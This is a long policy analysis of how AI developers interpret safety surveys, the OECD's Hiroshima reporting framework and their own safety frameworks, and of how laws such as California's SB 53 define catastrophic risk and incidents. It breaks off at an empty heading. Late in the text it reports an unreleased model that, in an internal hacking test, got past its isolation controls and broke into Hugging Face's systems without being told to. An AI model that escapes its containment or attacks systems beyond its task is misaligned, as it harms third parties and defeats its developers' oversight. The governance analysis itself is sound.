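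These answers seem surprising because OpenAI's framework was a year old and still in progress, whereas Google DeepMind had published the latest version of its framework only three days before the institute sent out the survey. Google DeepMind's comment that it has implemented everything "required by the policy and the risks we have detected" helps to explain this. Safety frameworks often reserve their strongest safeguards for models that reach some threshold of danger. If none of a company's models has reached it, the company doesn't yet need those safeguards.

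Google DeepMind apparently left such safeguards out of the count. A company that included them could have done just as much work and still answered "substantially". Anthropic and Meta may have included them, but neither listed what was missing in the space provided. Readers could tell whether Google DeepMind was really ahead if they had a list of each framework's safeguards, with the condition that triggers each one and the date it began operating.

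Even then, the companies would be measuring themselves against different documents. A short framework with few commitments is easier to implement fully than a long and demanding one. The documents also change. Anthropic issued a new version of its framework on 29 April, after the survey had gone out, so its answer could describe either version.

The reviewers may have missed Google DeepMind's answer, because their grading sheet lists the company's implementation as "in progress". The institute might instead have disagreed with the company or failed to update an old entry, but the sheet doesn't include a reason.

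Another question assumed that each company had a safety framework. The institute asked whether companies had a written policy requiring them to notify authorities if testing showed that a model was too dangerous to deploy under their own framework. Z.ai said it did, though it has published no framework. It may have an unpublished one, or it may have been thinking of its duties under Chinese law. OpenAI said it had no such policy. Google DeepMind chose "other" and quoted its framework, which says the company "aims" to share relevant information with governments in some cases. A less careful respondent could have counted that as a yes, but the quotation lets readers decide for themselves.

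The companies also interpreted "plan" differently. When asked whether they had a plan to keep artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most kinds of intellectual work) controllable and safe, OpenAI and Meta said they had published one. OpenAI linked to a page on its approach to safety, and Meta linked to its safety framework. The institute was looking for a detailed strategy and recorded finding none from either company. Anthropic said its plan was internal. When asked why it had not published the plan, it linked to a compliance document on its website.

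### What counts as a safety research team

The institute asked companies to describe any teams that focus primarily on technical AI safety research, and gave examples such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. It asked them to separate this forward-looking research from immediate product safety, such as stopping users from getting round a model's restrictions. It also asked them to estimate the number of technical staff, counting each person once.

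OpenAI named two leaders and eight "subteams and projects", Anthropic listed four areas of work "and more", and Meta named its teams. Only Z.ai gave a headcount. It reported a "Safety Center" with more than ten technical staff, but described the center's mission as immediate product safety, so the team may not be a research team by the institute's own distinction. Google DeepMind left the question blank.

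That blank clearly does not mean zero. The institute also keeps a list of published safety research relevant to extreme risks, which by the end of May 2026 contained 46 items from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind, 28 from OpenAI, nine from Meta and none from Z.ai. The list shows that Google DeepMind had plenty of research to report, but it can't replace a headcount because companies differ in how much of their research they publish. To compare team sizes, the institute would need staff lists with job descriptions, sorted by someone who applied a single definition to all five companies.

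The answers about emergencies may also reflect how willing each company was to tick a box. Z.ai ticked all five emergency measures. OpenAI and Anthropic ticked only "other", and then OpenAI described its arrangements and Anthropic supplied links. Each measure combined several conditions, so a company that met all but one had to leave the box empty, just like a company that met none. One measure required a company to be able to return a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, and to have tested this within the past year, including on models in internal use. OpenAI wrote that it can return models to earlier versions worldwide and did so "last year", after an update made one of them too flattering. It did not say whether it could do this within 12 hours or had tested it on models in internal use. Records of drills would show whether Z.ai is better prepared or read the conditions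 more loosely.

### A definition that worked

In its questions on internal deployment, the institute distinguished "development access", for specific teams that are testing a model or developing it further, from "broad deployment", when many teams have access for normal use. These definitions would largely have resolved the confusion at Dogwood. If its dozen engineers were testing the model or developing it further, they had development access, and broad deployment began on 2 April, after the tests had finished.

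The institute then asked whether external tests were complete before broad internal deployment. OpenAI said they finished afterwards, and Meta said before. The answers probably reflect a real difference in practice, because neither company disputed the question's terms and OpenAI had little to gain from a lenient reading that made it look worse. The index's summary calls OpenAI the only company to disclose this timing, although Meta also answered.

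Some doubt remains because "many teams" could mean five or fifty. The answers also depend on when the last test finished, so OpenAI may have completed much of its testing before the wider rollout. The dates when staff got access and when each tester finished would show how far apart the companies were. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not answer.

### Signs that nobody tested the form

The index describes how the institute chose its indicators, collected evidence and selected reviewers, but does not mention trying out the questions on likely respondents. Errors in the form suggest that any trial was brief. The list of models is outdated, the introduction gives the total number of questions as 34 while the index gives 35, and the heading for external testing gives six questions when there are seven. The institute seems to have added the question about testers' ties without updating the totals.

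The question about how long outside testers had access to the model has a more serious flaw. Companies had to pick one of five options, four of which were "more than" five, three, two and one weeks. If the longest access was six weeks, all four were true. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both picked "more than two weeks", which the grading sheets treat as between two and three. The companies probably meant that, but six weeks would also fit their answer. Asking a few respondents how they chose their answer would probably have exposed the problem.

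The institute kept most of the wording from earlier editions so that readers could compare answers over time. That is a good reason not to change questions lightly, but keeping the wording also preserves its faults. The comment boxes make up for some of these faults. Without OpenAI's notes, readers would not know that its "full" protection might stop at government agencies, or that its testers need permission to publish what they found before release. Comments are less likely to reveal a misunderstanding that the respondent didn't notice. A company that took "broad deployment" to mean whatever its own safety framework says would have had no reason to comment.

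## The G7 reporting framework and its pilot

The OECD tested the questions in the G7's AI reporting framework on 20 organisations before launching it, whereas the Future of Life Institute apparently did not test its survey this way. The G7, a group of seven large democracies, began the Hiroshima AI Process at a summit in Japan in 2023 and agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. It then asked the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, to find a way to monitor how developers apply the code. When the framework opened in February 2025, the OECD (2025) announced that companies could provide "comparable information" on how they manage AI risks.

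### Who reports, and why in their own words

Reporting is voluntary and open to organisations that develop or deploy advanced AI in any country that belongs to the OECD or a related partnership on AI, or that has adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. Participating organisations must answer every question, confirm that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge, and report again each year. OECD staff check that the organisation is eligible, that no answer is missing and that the links work. They do not check whether the answers are true, though the OECD can remove an organisation from its public list if its conduct turns out not to match its report.

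The first version had 39 questions in seven sections: finding risks, managing them, publishing information about AI systems, governance (including the handling of incidents), labels for AI-generated content, safety research, and projects that benefit society. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) explains that the framework set no page limit and left the questions open so that organisations could share as much detail as they were able to. A telephone company that buys its models and a laboratory that trains them could both take part. Each organisation decided whether to describe particular models, the whole company or a mixture.

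### What the pilot participants asked for

The pilot ran from 19 July to 6 September 2024, although the Italian government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) gives 9 July as the start. The 20 organisations came from ten countries and included large technology companies, start-ups, universities and firms that audit AI. They filled in the whole of the OECD's draft *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024) online. The draft had a comment box after the questions on each of the code's 11 actions, where participants could say how clear and easy the questions were, how long they took to answer, and how much consultation they required. The OECD kept the submissions confidential to encourage candour.

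The OECD's *Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework* (2024) summarises the comments. Fourteen organisations wanted the OECD to merge repetitive questions, and 13 wanted more formatting options, such as bullet points. Twelve asked for clearer instructions, including word limits and examples. Nine asked for explanations of ambiguous terms, such as "advanced AI systems", "unreasonable risks" and "significant incidents".

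An organisation's answer could depend on how it interprets any of these terms. "Advanced AI systems" might mean only the largest general-purpose models, or anything built with machine learning. A company that counts only injuries as significant incidents will report fewer incidents than a company that also counts a leak of users' conversations. The words "significant incidents" don't appear in the draft, which refers once to "serious incidents". Either the participants or the OECD must have changed the wording, much as Dogwood's analyst did when she messaged the head of research.

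### From the draft to the launched version

In response to the complaint about repetition, the OECD cut the framework from 53 numbered questions in the draft to 39 in the launched version, partly by combining several questions into one. One item in the downloadable copy of the launched version, *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, asks whether the organisation uses metrics to evaluate risks, whether a wide range of people can report incidents to it, and whether it rewards those who disclose problems. There is one text box for all three answers. If a company writes only about its bug bounty, readers can't tell whether it lacks the other two practices or just didn't mention them.

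The OECD also moved further towards free text. In the draft, 25 of the 53 questions began with a yes/no choice, usually followed by space to elaborate. The downloadable copy of the launched version has only one question marked "Yes/No".

That copy defines none of the three ambiguous terms. "Significant incidents" doesn't appear in it, and the first question asks organisations how they define different types of risk, "such as unreasonable risks". This is a sensible way to learn how definitions vary, and better than letting each company apply its own silently. But the companies still have no common definition, so their later answers about managing risk may concern different risks.

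The OECD has a definition of "advanced AI system" for deciding who can take part. As Bogen and colleagues describe it, the term means a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. That would include an ordinary spam filter. TELUS Digital, a Canadian company, marked several sections "not applicable" because it does not deploy advanced AI systems, so it may have used a narrower definition.

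### Misreadings that nobody reports

Participants could use the comment boxes to report only the difficulties they had noticed, whereas the probes in a cognitive interview can also uncover ones they hadn't noticed. Nine of the 20 organisations called some terms ambiguous, but some of the other 11 may have found the same terms clear and still understood them differently.

For example, one option in the draft was "Independent external tests". Cedar's employee might have used the comment box to ask whether a paid firm counts, but Alder's employee had no doubts and so would have had nothing to report.

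The pilot had some advantages over interviews. Participants had to complete the entire form, so they could tell the OECD how much time and consultation it took, which is hard to learn in a 45-minute conversation about a few questions. The OECD also received their draft answers and could have checked, for example, whether some organisations had described a single model and others a whole company, but its published findings cover only the comments.

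After the launch, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) interviewed people at 11 of the first 19 organisations to report, usually the people who had drafted the answers, for *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*. Many said the intent of some questions was unclear and they hadn't known how much detail to give. Some were unsure whether to write about specific models or company-wide policies, and some organisations that both build and use AI did not know which role to answer for.

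Ema and colleagues also observed that common words in the reports, such as "safety", "quality" and "transparency", often differed slightly in meaning between organisations. The OECD's three examples of ambiguous terms from the pilot include none of these words, perhaps because they seemed too familiar to need defining. Even these interviews may have missed some misreadings, because their published sample questions cover opinions about the framework, not what a company meant by a particular answer.

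### Ten pages from Anthropic, sixty from Microsoft

The 24 reports submitted by late November 2025 ranged from nine to 60 pages. Bogen and colleagues list Microsoft's report at 60 pages, OpenAI's at 30 and Anthropic's at 10. Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea submitted 14 pages, and MGOIT, a Romanian company with fewer than ten employees, submitted 22. Length is a poor measure of how much an organisation does to manage AI risks, since even a school's report was longer than Anthropic's.

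Anthropic's report is short partly because it refers readers elsewhere. When asked how it defines and classifies risks, Anthropic (2025) replied, "Please see the “Risk Identification” section of our Transparency Hub", which is part of its website. It answered the next question, about how it identifies and evaluates risks, with similar references. About a third of the organisations relied heavily on links. Linking means a company doesn't have to maintain two descriptions of the same practice, but Bogen and colleagues point out that the linked pages can change. A reader who follows a link from a 2025 report may find a description of the company's 2026 practices and compare it with another company's practices from 2025.

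The organisations also differed in what they reported on. Thirteen wrote about the whole company, ten combined company policies with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about models. Eight answered mostly as AI developers and six as deployers, while the other ten took mixed or different approaches. A reader who compares two organisations' answers on testing may therefore be comparing one's general policy with the other's work on a single product.

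The choices partly followed the kind of organisation, as Bogen and colleagues found:

- Developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build, relied heavily on their own safety frameworks and system cards. They were vague about how these policies work in practice.
- Telecommunications companies described AI as one part of their existing risk management, with ethics committees and legal reviews. They wrote little about risks specific to the most advanced models.
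- Many smaller developers gave details of their testing but said little about governance.
- Data Privacy and AI, a German consultancy, outlined how it advises clients. Its report therefore describes practices that it recommends to others, who may or may not follow them.

Perset and Fialho Esposito analysed the first 20 reports for the OECD in *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025). According to the OECD's summary of their findings, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, companies that serve consumers tend to publish documents about their models, while those that supply other businesses disclose information mainly through contracts. A supplier with a thin public report may therefore have told its customers more. *G7 AI transparency reporting* acknowledges that comparability between reports is "sometimes limited".

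Longer answers were not necessarily easier to compare. Bogen and colleagues found that most organisations did not clearly distinguish practices already in place from those they were planning or trying out. Organisations described their red teaming but rarely gave error rates or other results. Some of this vagueness came from the questions, many of which asked whether an organisation did something without asking for specifics.

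### The case for free text

A fixed list of options would also have caused problems. Bogen and colleagues argue that a uniform format could be irrelevant to some organisations, impossible for others to complete, or misleading. For instance, a company that adapts someone else's model can't say much about how the original developer collected its training data, but in free text it can explain why. Some of the people Ema and colleagues interviewed also saw an advantage in the loose definition of advanced AI, because it left room for newer developments such as AI agents and improved small models.

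Free-text answers can also reveal differences in how companies interpret a question. If Alder writes that a testing firm spent four days typing prompts into its model, readers can judge whether that is independent external testing, and they have much of what an interviewer would have asked for. But the OECD can't count on Alder to volunteer the number of days, and a company with an unimpressive practice has a reason to describe it briefly.

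Many organisations found preparing a report useful internally. It made their legal, technical and management teams talk to one another, clarified who was responsible for what, and let them compare their practices with those of their peers. Most of these benefits don't depend on free text, because a company would also have to consult its departments to fill in a detailed list of tick boxes.

A more uniform format would also make ranking easier, which gave participants another reason to resist it. When Ema and colleagues showed a sample ranking at a meeting in June 2025, some participants objected strongly because they worried that simple scores would discourage organisations from taking part. Yet even with a flexible format, fewer than half of the 17 organisations that helped develop the framework had submitted a report by late 2025. Bogen and colleagues note that flexibility can even discourage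 companies from reporting, because deciding what to include takes time and a company with unusually good practices gains little if readers can't see that they are better.

The best argument for free text is specific to the first round, because in 2024 nobody had a reliable list of what such varied organisations do about AI risk. Any list of options would have left out practices its writers hadn't thought of, and open answers provided material for a better list. Bogen and colleagues recommend combining structured and open questions in later rounds.

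### Version 2.0

The OECD adopted such a mixture in its *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, launched on 28 May 2026. Most of the 31 numbered questions combine tick boxes with space for an explanation. Organisations now state whether they develop models, build applications or deploy AI, and the OECD labels each question with the roles it suits. This makes it easier to compare developers with other developers. The OECD defines the three roles and terms such as "red teaming" and "agentic AI". It still uses "advanced AI systems" without defining it, and asks each organisation how it decides when a severe risk becomes "unreasonable".

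The wording on outside testing has changed with every version:

| Version | What the OECD asks about | Form of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot draft (2024) | "Independent external tests" | Tick box, then a description |
| Version 1.0 (2025) | Use of "external independent expertise" to identify and assess risks | Free text |
| Version 2.0 (2026) | "Independent third-party red teaming" | Tick box, then whether a national AI safety institute took part |

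Under version 2.0, Alder would tick the box for third-party red teaming, but Cedar, with the same contract, would not. Birch might also leave it empty, because a footnote defines red teaming as imitating an adversary's attack on "an enterprise's security posture", which doesn't obviously describe a university laboratory studying how a model works inside. Birch could tick a different box, for structured techniques to explore a model's behaviour, but that box doesn't show whether outsiders did the work. Birch could also mention the laboratory in a later text box about how it decides to deploy a model. If Birch left the red teaming box empty, anyone who counted only those ticks would rank Alder above Birch.

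The footnote also fits poorly with what some developers mean by red teaming. A company that hires chemists to try to get weapons advice from its model would probably call this red teaming, although nobody is attacking an enterprise's security.

A tick can also cover very different amounts of work. For several questions, organisations tick whatever applies to "any" of their AI products or technologies, so a company that publishes test results for one product gives the same answer as one that publishes them for all. An empty box doesn't always mean that a safeguard is missing. On security during testing, organisations may tick boxes at whatever level of detail they consider appropriate, or describe their approach generally under "other", so a company with all the safeguards could leave every specific box empty.

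Companies may well report more practices under the second version than the first even if their practices have not changed, because a list reminds people of things they would not have thought to mention. This probably happened in the European survey of business AI use.

The OECD revised version 2.0 of the framework after a pilot with organisations from seven countries and comments from individual experts. *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* invited organisations to complete a questionnaire with yes-or-no and open questions, which the OECD estimated would take three to four hours. The OECD's launch notice (2026) lists the resulting improvements but not the difficulties that participants reported.

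At least one difficulty remained in the final form. Organisations have to give a single answer of "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to two questions: whether they publish documentation on what their systems can and can't do, and whether non-technical readers can understand it. A company whose documentation only engineers can follow cannot answer accurately.

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications now offers a guide in Japanese that explains the intent of each question in the reporting framework and what an answer might contain. Japanese companies that use it should interpret the questions more consistently, which will make their reports easier to compare with one another. But unless companies elsewhere get equivalent guidance, the guide could also make Japanese reports differ from foreign ones for reasons unrelated to safety practices.

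## Safety frameworks and disclosure laws

Companies that report to the OECD at least answer the same questions, but each company defines its own terms in its safety framework. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have roughly the same structure and use similar-sounding labels. OpenAI recognises "High" and "Critical" capability, Google DeepMind has "Critical Capability Levels", and Meta rates models as "moderate or lower risk". All four companies assess the danger of biological weapons, so that is a good area for comparing what the labels mean.

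### Four ways to rate the same danger

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026 sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon and deploy it, with serious potential for catastrophe. The upper threshold concerns new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred.

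OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels. A model has High capability if it gives novices "meaningful" help to create a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It has Critical capability if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can produce a new or regulated biological threat from start to finish without human help.

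The two lower levels are similar but not equivalent. A model that could help a biology graduate make a known agent but not deploy it would have High capability by OpenAI's definition, but it would not reach Anthropic's threshold, which also requires help with deployment. The upper levels differ more. A model that ran an automated laboratory and produced a known, regulated agent by itself would be Critical for OpenAI, which would have to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The same model would reach only Anthropic's lower threshold because the agent isn't new, and Anthropic would have to maintain or improve its existing protections.

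The companies also use different baselines to measure how much a model helps. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic, for its upper threshold, uses a hypothetical world in which the best AI models are those of 2023. A later baseline makes the same model look less helpful, because people could already do more without it.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then defines a Critical Capability Level as the minimum capability a model would need to cause it. In April 2026 the company added "Tracked Capability Levels" for lesser but still significant risks, including chemical and biological ones.

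All these definitions leave a lot to judgement, and the companies gather their evidence differently. OpenAI runs automated tests and decides in advance what score on each would suggest that a model may have crossed a threshold. A group of its leaders then weighs the results and can order deeper studies, such as laboratory trials by outsiders. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" that warn it before a model reaches a critical level. If a model reaches an alert threshold but still seems far from the critical level, the company may move the alert threshold. Anthropic stopped committing to particular tests in October 2024, arguing that they might miss new risks or prove too cautious. It now presents its evidence and reasoning in a Risk Report every three to six months.

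Readers can't use a test score to translate one company's levels into another's. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* gives virology test scores of 51.9 for Meta's model, 49.5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 46.9 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. These scores are comparable because the test is the same, but each company combines such scores with other evidence and judges the result by its own definition of each level.

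### Whether safeguards count

A company can rate a model's capabilities or the risk that remains after safeguards are applied. OpenAI assigns levels based on capabilities, and tests a version of the model that rarely refuses requests. Google DeepMind also defines its levels "absent mitigation measures". Both companies then assess the remaining risk separately. Meta's published ratings include the safeguards. It found that Muse Spark Contemplating operates within the "moderate or lower risk" threshold with its protections on and "when deployed within Meta AI", the company's own product.

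Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, train identical models that could help a novice make a known biological weapon, and add identical filters that block nearly all requests for such help. Alder follows OpenAI's method and announces that its model has High capability. Birch follows Meta's and announces that its model poses moderate or lower risk. A reader would naturally think Alder's model was more dangerous.

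Meta's kind of rating probably gives users of a product the information they want. It is less useful for judging what would happen if someone stole the model and ran it without the filters, the situation a capability rating describes best. Someone comparing the four companies would need both ratings for each model.

| Company | Do safeguards count towards the label? | What must follow at the lower biological level |
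|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No, but it reports the remaining risk | It keeps its current protections or stronger ones, and publishes updates |
| OpenAI | No, but it assesses the remaining risk | It meets a set standard of security, and adds safeguards against misuse before outside release |
| Google DeepMind | No, but it assesses the remaining risk | It reduces the remaining risk to an acceptable level before outside release, and secures the model adequately |
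| Meta | Yes | The rating already reflects the safeguards, and informs the decision to launch |

What counts as acceptable can also depend on other companies. Google DeepMind considers whether equally capable models with few safeguards are already public, since its own release would then add little risk. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and publicly acknowledge the change, and it must remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic promises to delay development in certain cases, such as when it is clearly ahead, or when all its close competitors can show that they have contained the risk. Any of the three could treat the same model differently six months later because of something a competitor did.

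A checklist of features hides most of the differences between these policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds conditions for halting development in eight companies' policies, including those of all four companies discussed here. OpenAI's condition is a level of capability. Anthropic's promises to delay now depend largely on where its competitors stand, though it says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases. Both companies could answer yes to a questionnaire that asked whether they had conditions for a pause.

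### When a company revises its own terms

It can be hard to predict from a company's framework what the company will do, as OpenAI's first potentially Critical model illustrates. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewriting was still under way. By then OpenAI had determined that a model called Astra might be Critical for cyberattacks. Another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

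OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer, restarting it on 28 August under new security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

The framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, so the new requirements may have satisfied it. But a reader who took "Critical" to mean a long halt would have been wrong. Comparing the framework with Anthropic's policy would not have helped either. That policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so an Anthropic model with the same hacking ability would not reach any of its levels on that ground.

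Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Some of the changes were minor, but over the years it has altered the meaning of several terms without changing their names. "AI Safety Level" once described both models and safeguards, but since October 2024 it has described only safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed what "level 3 security" requires, so that it no longer includes protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the relevant threats didn't call for such protection, which may be right.

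The February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* went further. Under an earlier version, the company could deploy a model that had passed a threshold once it had put the required safeguards in place and run a follow-up assessment. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following those recommendations on its own. Anthropic could truthfully have said "we comply with our policy" in both 2025 and 2026 while describing different obligations.

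One of Anthropic's thresholds shows why companies make these revisions. It is meant to identify when AI begins to speed up AI research dramatically, which Anthropic judges by looking for a doubling in the rate of progress. Anthropic revised it in April and again in July. Under the July version, the threshold is not crossed if AI tools make research much faster but something else slows it down, so that overall progress stays level. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and its explanation is reasonable. Still, if it stated in both June and August that no model had crossed the threshold, the two statements might not rule out the same things.

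The other companies have also changed their terms. In 2025 OpenAI dropped its "low" and "medium" levels, stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, and moved nuclear weapons to a list of subjects for research. A report of "no High capability in any category" would therefore cover different dangers before and after the change. Google DeepMind has published four versions of its framework since May 2024, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, and the latest merges two risk areas. With the new tracked levels, a Google model can now reach "a level" with capabilities that would have reached none in March 2026. Meta replaced its framework in 2026 with one that it says covers more types of risk, including loss of control.

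Anthropic publishes a log of changes to its safety framework, so readers can find out which definition applied on a given date. This is much harder when a published rating doesn't give the framework version.

### What the laws define

Legislators can give companies a common vocabulary, and California has begun to do so with SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

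The companies have responded by writing additional documents. OpenAI wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its obligations in California and Europe, and kept the Preparedness Framework for its own purposes. The new document defines a catastrophic event as one that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The Preparedness Framework defines "severe harm" as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An accident that killed 200 people would therefore be catastrophic under the new framework but fall short of severe under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI acknowledges that its definitions may differ.

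Anthropic similarly separates its voluntary policy, which gives "catastrophic risk" its "plain meaning" and cites existential threats as an example, from the documents that address the legal definition. Comparisons between Anthropic and OpenAI should therefore use the same type of document for both companies, either legal filings or voluntary frameworks.

Even a numerical definition can change when a company restates it. California's law counts serious injuries as well as deaths, but the sentence where OpenAI gives its figures mentions only "fatalities". This is probably shorthand, because OpenAI says elsewhere in the document that it intends to cover every catastrophic risk under the law. Still, a reader who relied on that sentence would not count an accident that seriously injured 60 people and killed none.

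The EU has no such numbers. Its AI Act defines a systemic risk by its effects on matters such as public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and by its ability to spread widely. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the act, names four risks that signatories must always assess: weapons of the kinds on California's list, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation, which isn't on California's list. OpenAI covers manipulation in its new document but has set no levels for it, and calls its approach "exploratory". Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, so it still has to comply with the act but doesn't have to use the code's terms to show that it does.

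New York's legislature first set the harm threshold in its RAISE Act at 100 deaths or serious injuries, then amended the act to bring it closer to California's law. The amended act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

### What the laws leave to the company

SB 53 gives large developers a common definition of catastrophe but lets them choose their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. They must explain how they set and assess those thresholds. OpenAI's legal document therefore repeats the Preparedness Framework's biological levels almost word for word, under the names "Tier 2" and "Tier 3", although the legal definition of catastrophe covers far smaller harms than the framework's. Another developer could use the same legal definition and act much earlier or later.

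Developers also have to interpret what counts as an incident. SB 53 recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three involve actual harm: a catastrophic risk that comes about, death or injury caused by loss of control of a model, and death or injury caused by theft of or tampering with a model. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring. The developer must report this if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless it happened in a test designed to produce such behaviour.

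The Hugging Face break-in shows how much can depend on these words. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models were taking an internal test of hacking ability with reduced safeguards. They got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised Hugging Face's systems, which nobody had told them to attack. Unless someone was hurt, only the fourth kind of incident could apply. Lawyers would then have to decide whether getting past a barrier is deception and whether a test of hacking was designed to produce an escape, and lawyers at two companies could reasonably disagree.

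The European code is broader on this point because it requires companies to report a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody is injured, with a first report due within five days. A company might therefore have to report such a breach to the European authorities but not to California. The deadlines differ too. California normally allows 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and New York will allow 72 hours. A report filed after three days is likely to contain less than one filed after two weeks on the same event.

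OpenAI's internal definition of "AI safety incident" is broader than the legal one, and its staff decide which incidents the law requires it to report. This is sensible, since a company should investigate more than it must disclose. It also means that the number of incidents a company reports depends on how thoroughly it looks for them and how its staff interpret the law, as well as on how often incidents occur.

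The laws differ most on independent assessment. California requires large developers to describe how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, and how far outside evaluators were involved with each new model. A company could comply even if it reports very little involvement. The European code generally expects outside evaluation, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator. Illinois accepts a paid auditor whose fee doesn't depend on the findings. Anthropic's rule for outside reviewers of its Risk Reports is stricter in one respect, because it excludes teams that depend entirely on AI companies for their revenue, reputation and success. A testing firm that works only for AI companies might therefore qualify as an auditor in Illinois but not as a reviewer for Anthropic.

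Companies can also withhold parts of what they file. SB 53 lets them redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Anthropic has similar rules for its Risk Reports and discloses each redaction, though it warns that the reasons it gives will often be "very high-level". In Europe, the public sees only a summary of OpenAI's safety and security framework.

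A marked redaction is more useful than an unmarked omission because it shows that the company has something to report. But if one company redacts the number of days its testers had and another publishes its own figure, readers still can't tell which company gave its testers more time.

### The dispute over standard definitions

Singer and colleagues list the level of detail in safety frameworks among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. SB 53 relies on companies, which have much of the expertise, to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and on government bodies to verify the companies' claims. They warn that a government may lock in policies that don't work if it acts too soon, or leave people exposed to serious harm if it waits.

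Both sides of the dispute can draw on that argument. If the law is meant to collect evidence for later policy, the filings have to be comparable enough to combine. If 20 companies each defined "High" differently, legislators would learn little about which practices work. The companies accept part of this case. OpenAI has called for "harmonized frameworks" for transparency. Anthropic concedes that under its flexible approach, one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's, and it wants countries to align their standards of evidence.

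The argument against fixed terms is that they date quickly. Anthropic found that listing specific controls for future models was "overly rigid", and that detailed rules about testing became outdated as research advanced. If a legislature had copied Anthropic's research threshold into law in February 2026, the text would have been two revisions behind by July. Legislators have partly foreseen this. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of the models and developers that SB 53 covers, but this review does not include the definition of catastrophic risk.

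Uniform terms can also fit some companies badly. A rule requiring every company to report how many dangerous requests its filters block would suit OpenAI, which runs its models on its own systems. Mistral's models can be run by other people, and Mistral has no filter on those copies. It would have to leave the answer blank or describe only its own service, and either would mislead anyone who compared its report with OpenAI's.

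These objections are persuasive against fixing tests and safeguards by law, because both change quickly and depend on the product, but they are much weaker against standard terms for reporting results. A regulator could require each company to state whether its label takes safeguards into account, which versions of the model and framework it used, and which year's tools it used as the baseline. These requirements would not dictate how companies test a model or when they stop developing it.

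A company that redefines a threshold could start a new data series, as the US Census Bureau did, but it would do better to assess an older model under both definitions. If that model's level changed, readers would know that the new definition was responsible.

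## Self-interest in reporting, and what outside checks can settle

Regulators can define terms, but a company that understands a question may still prefer the answer that makes it look best. Alder, Cedar and Dogwood misled readers only because their employees understood words differently. Real companies may also mislead readers because they want to sell products and avoid lawsuits.

Suppose Alder gets the question about "independent external testing" again, and this time its policy manager fills in the form. She knows that readers disagree about whether a testing firm that Alder pays would count. The form doesn't settle this, and a "yes" will raise Alder's grade, so she answers yes. She hasn't lied, and her answer is identical to the one her colleague gave earlier without noticing the ambiguity.

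Shading an answer means choosing the most flattering of several defensible readings. It is hard to tell from misunderstanding, partly because people can adopt a flattering reading without noticing the alternatives. Cognitive interviews are of limited use here, because an interviewer would learn that Alder counts paid firms, but an employee who chose that reading to get a better grade would be unlikely to admit it.

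The direction of a company's errors is better evidence of whether it misunderstood the questions or shaded its answers. Misunderstandings sometimes hurt the company, as Cedar's did, whereas shading nearly always helps it. A company that shades its answers may also define a term broadly for customers and narrowly for a regulator. If a surveyor points out the intended meaning, a company that misread the question has little reason to keep its original answer.

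### Why companies shade their answers

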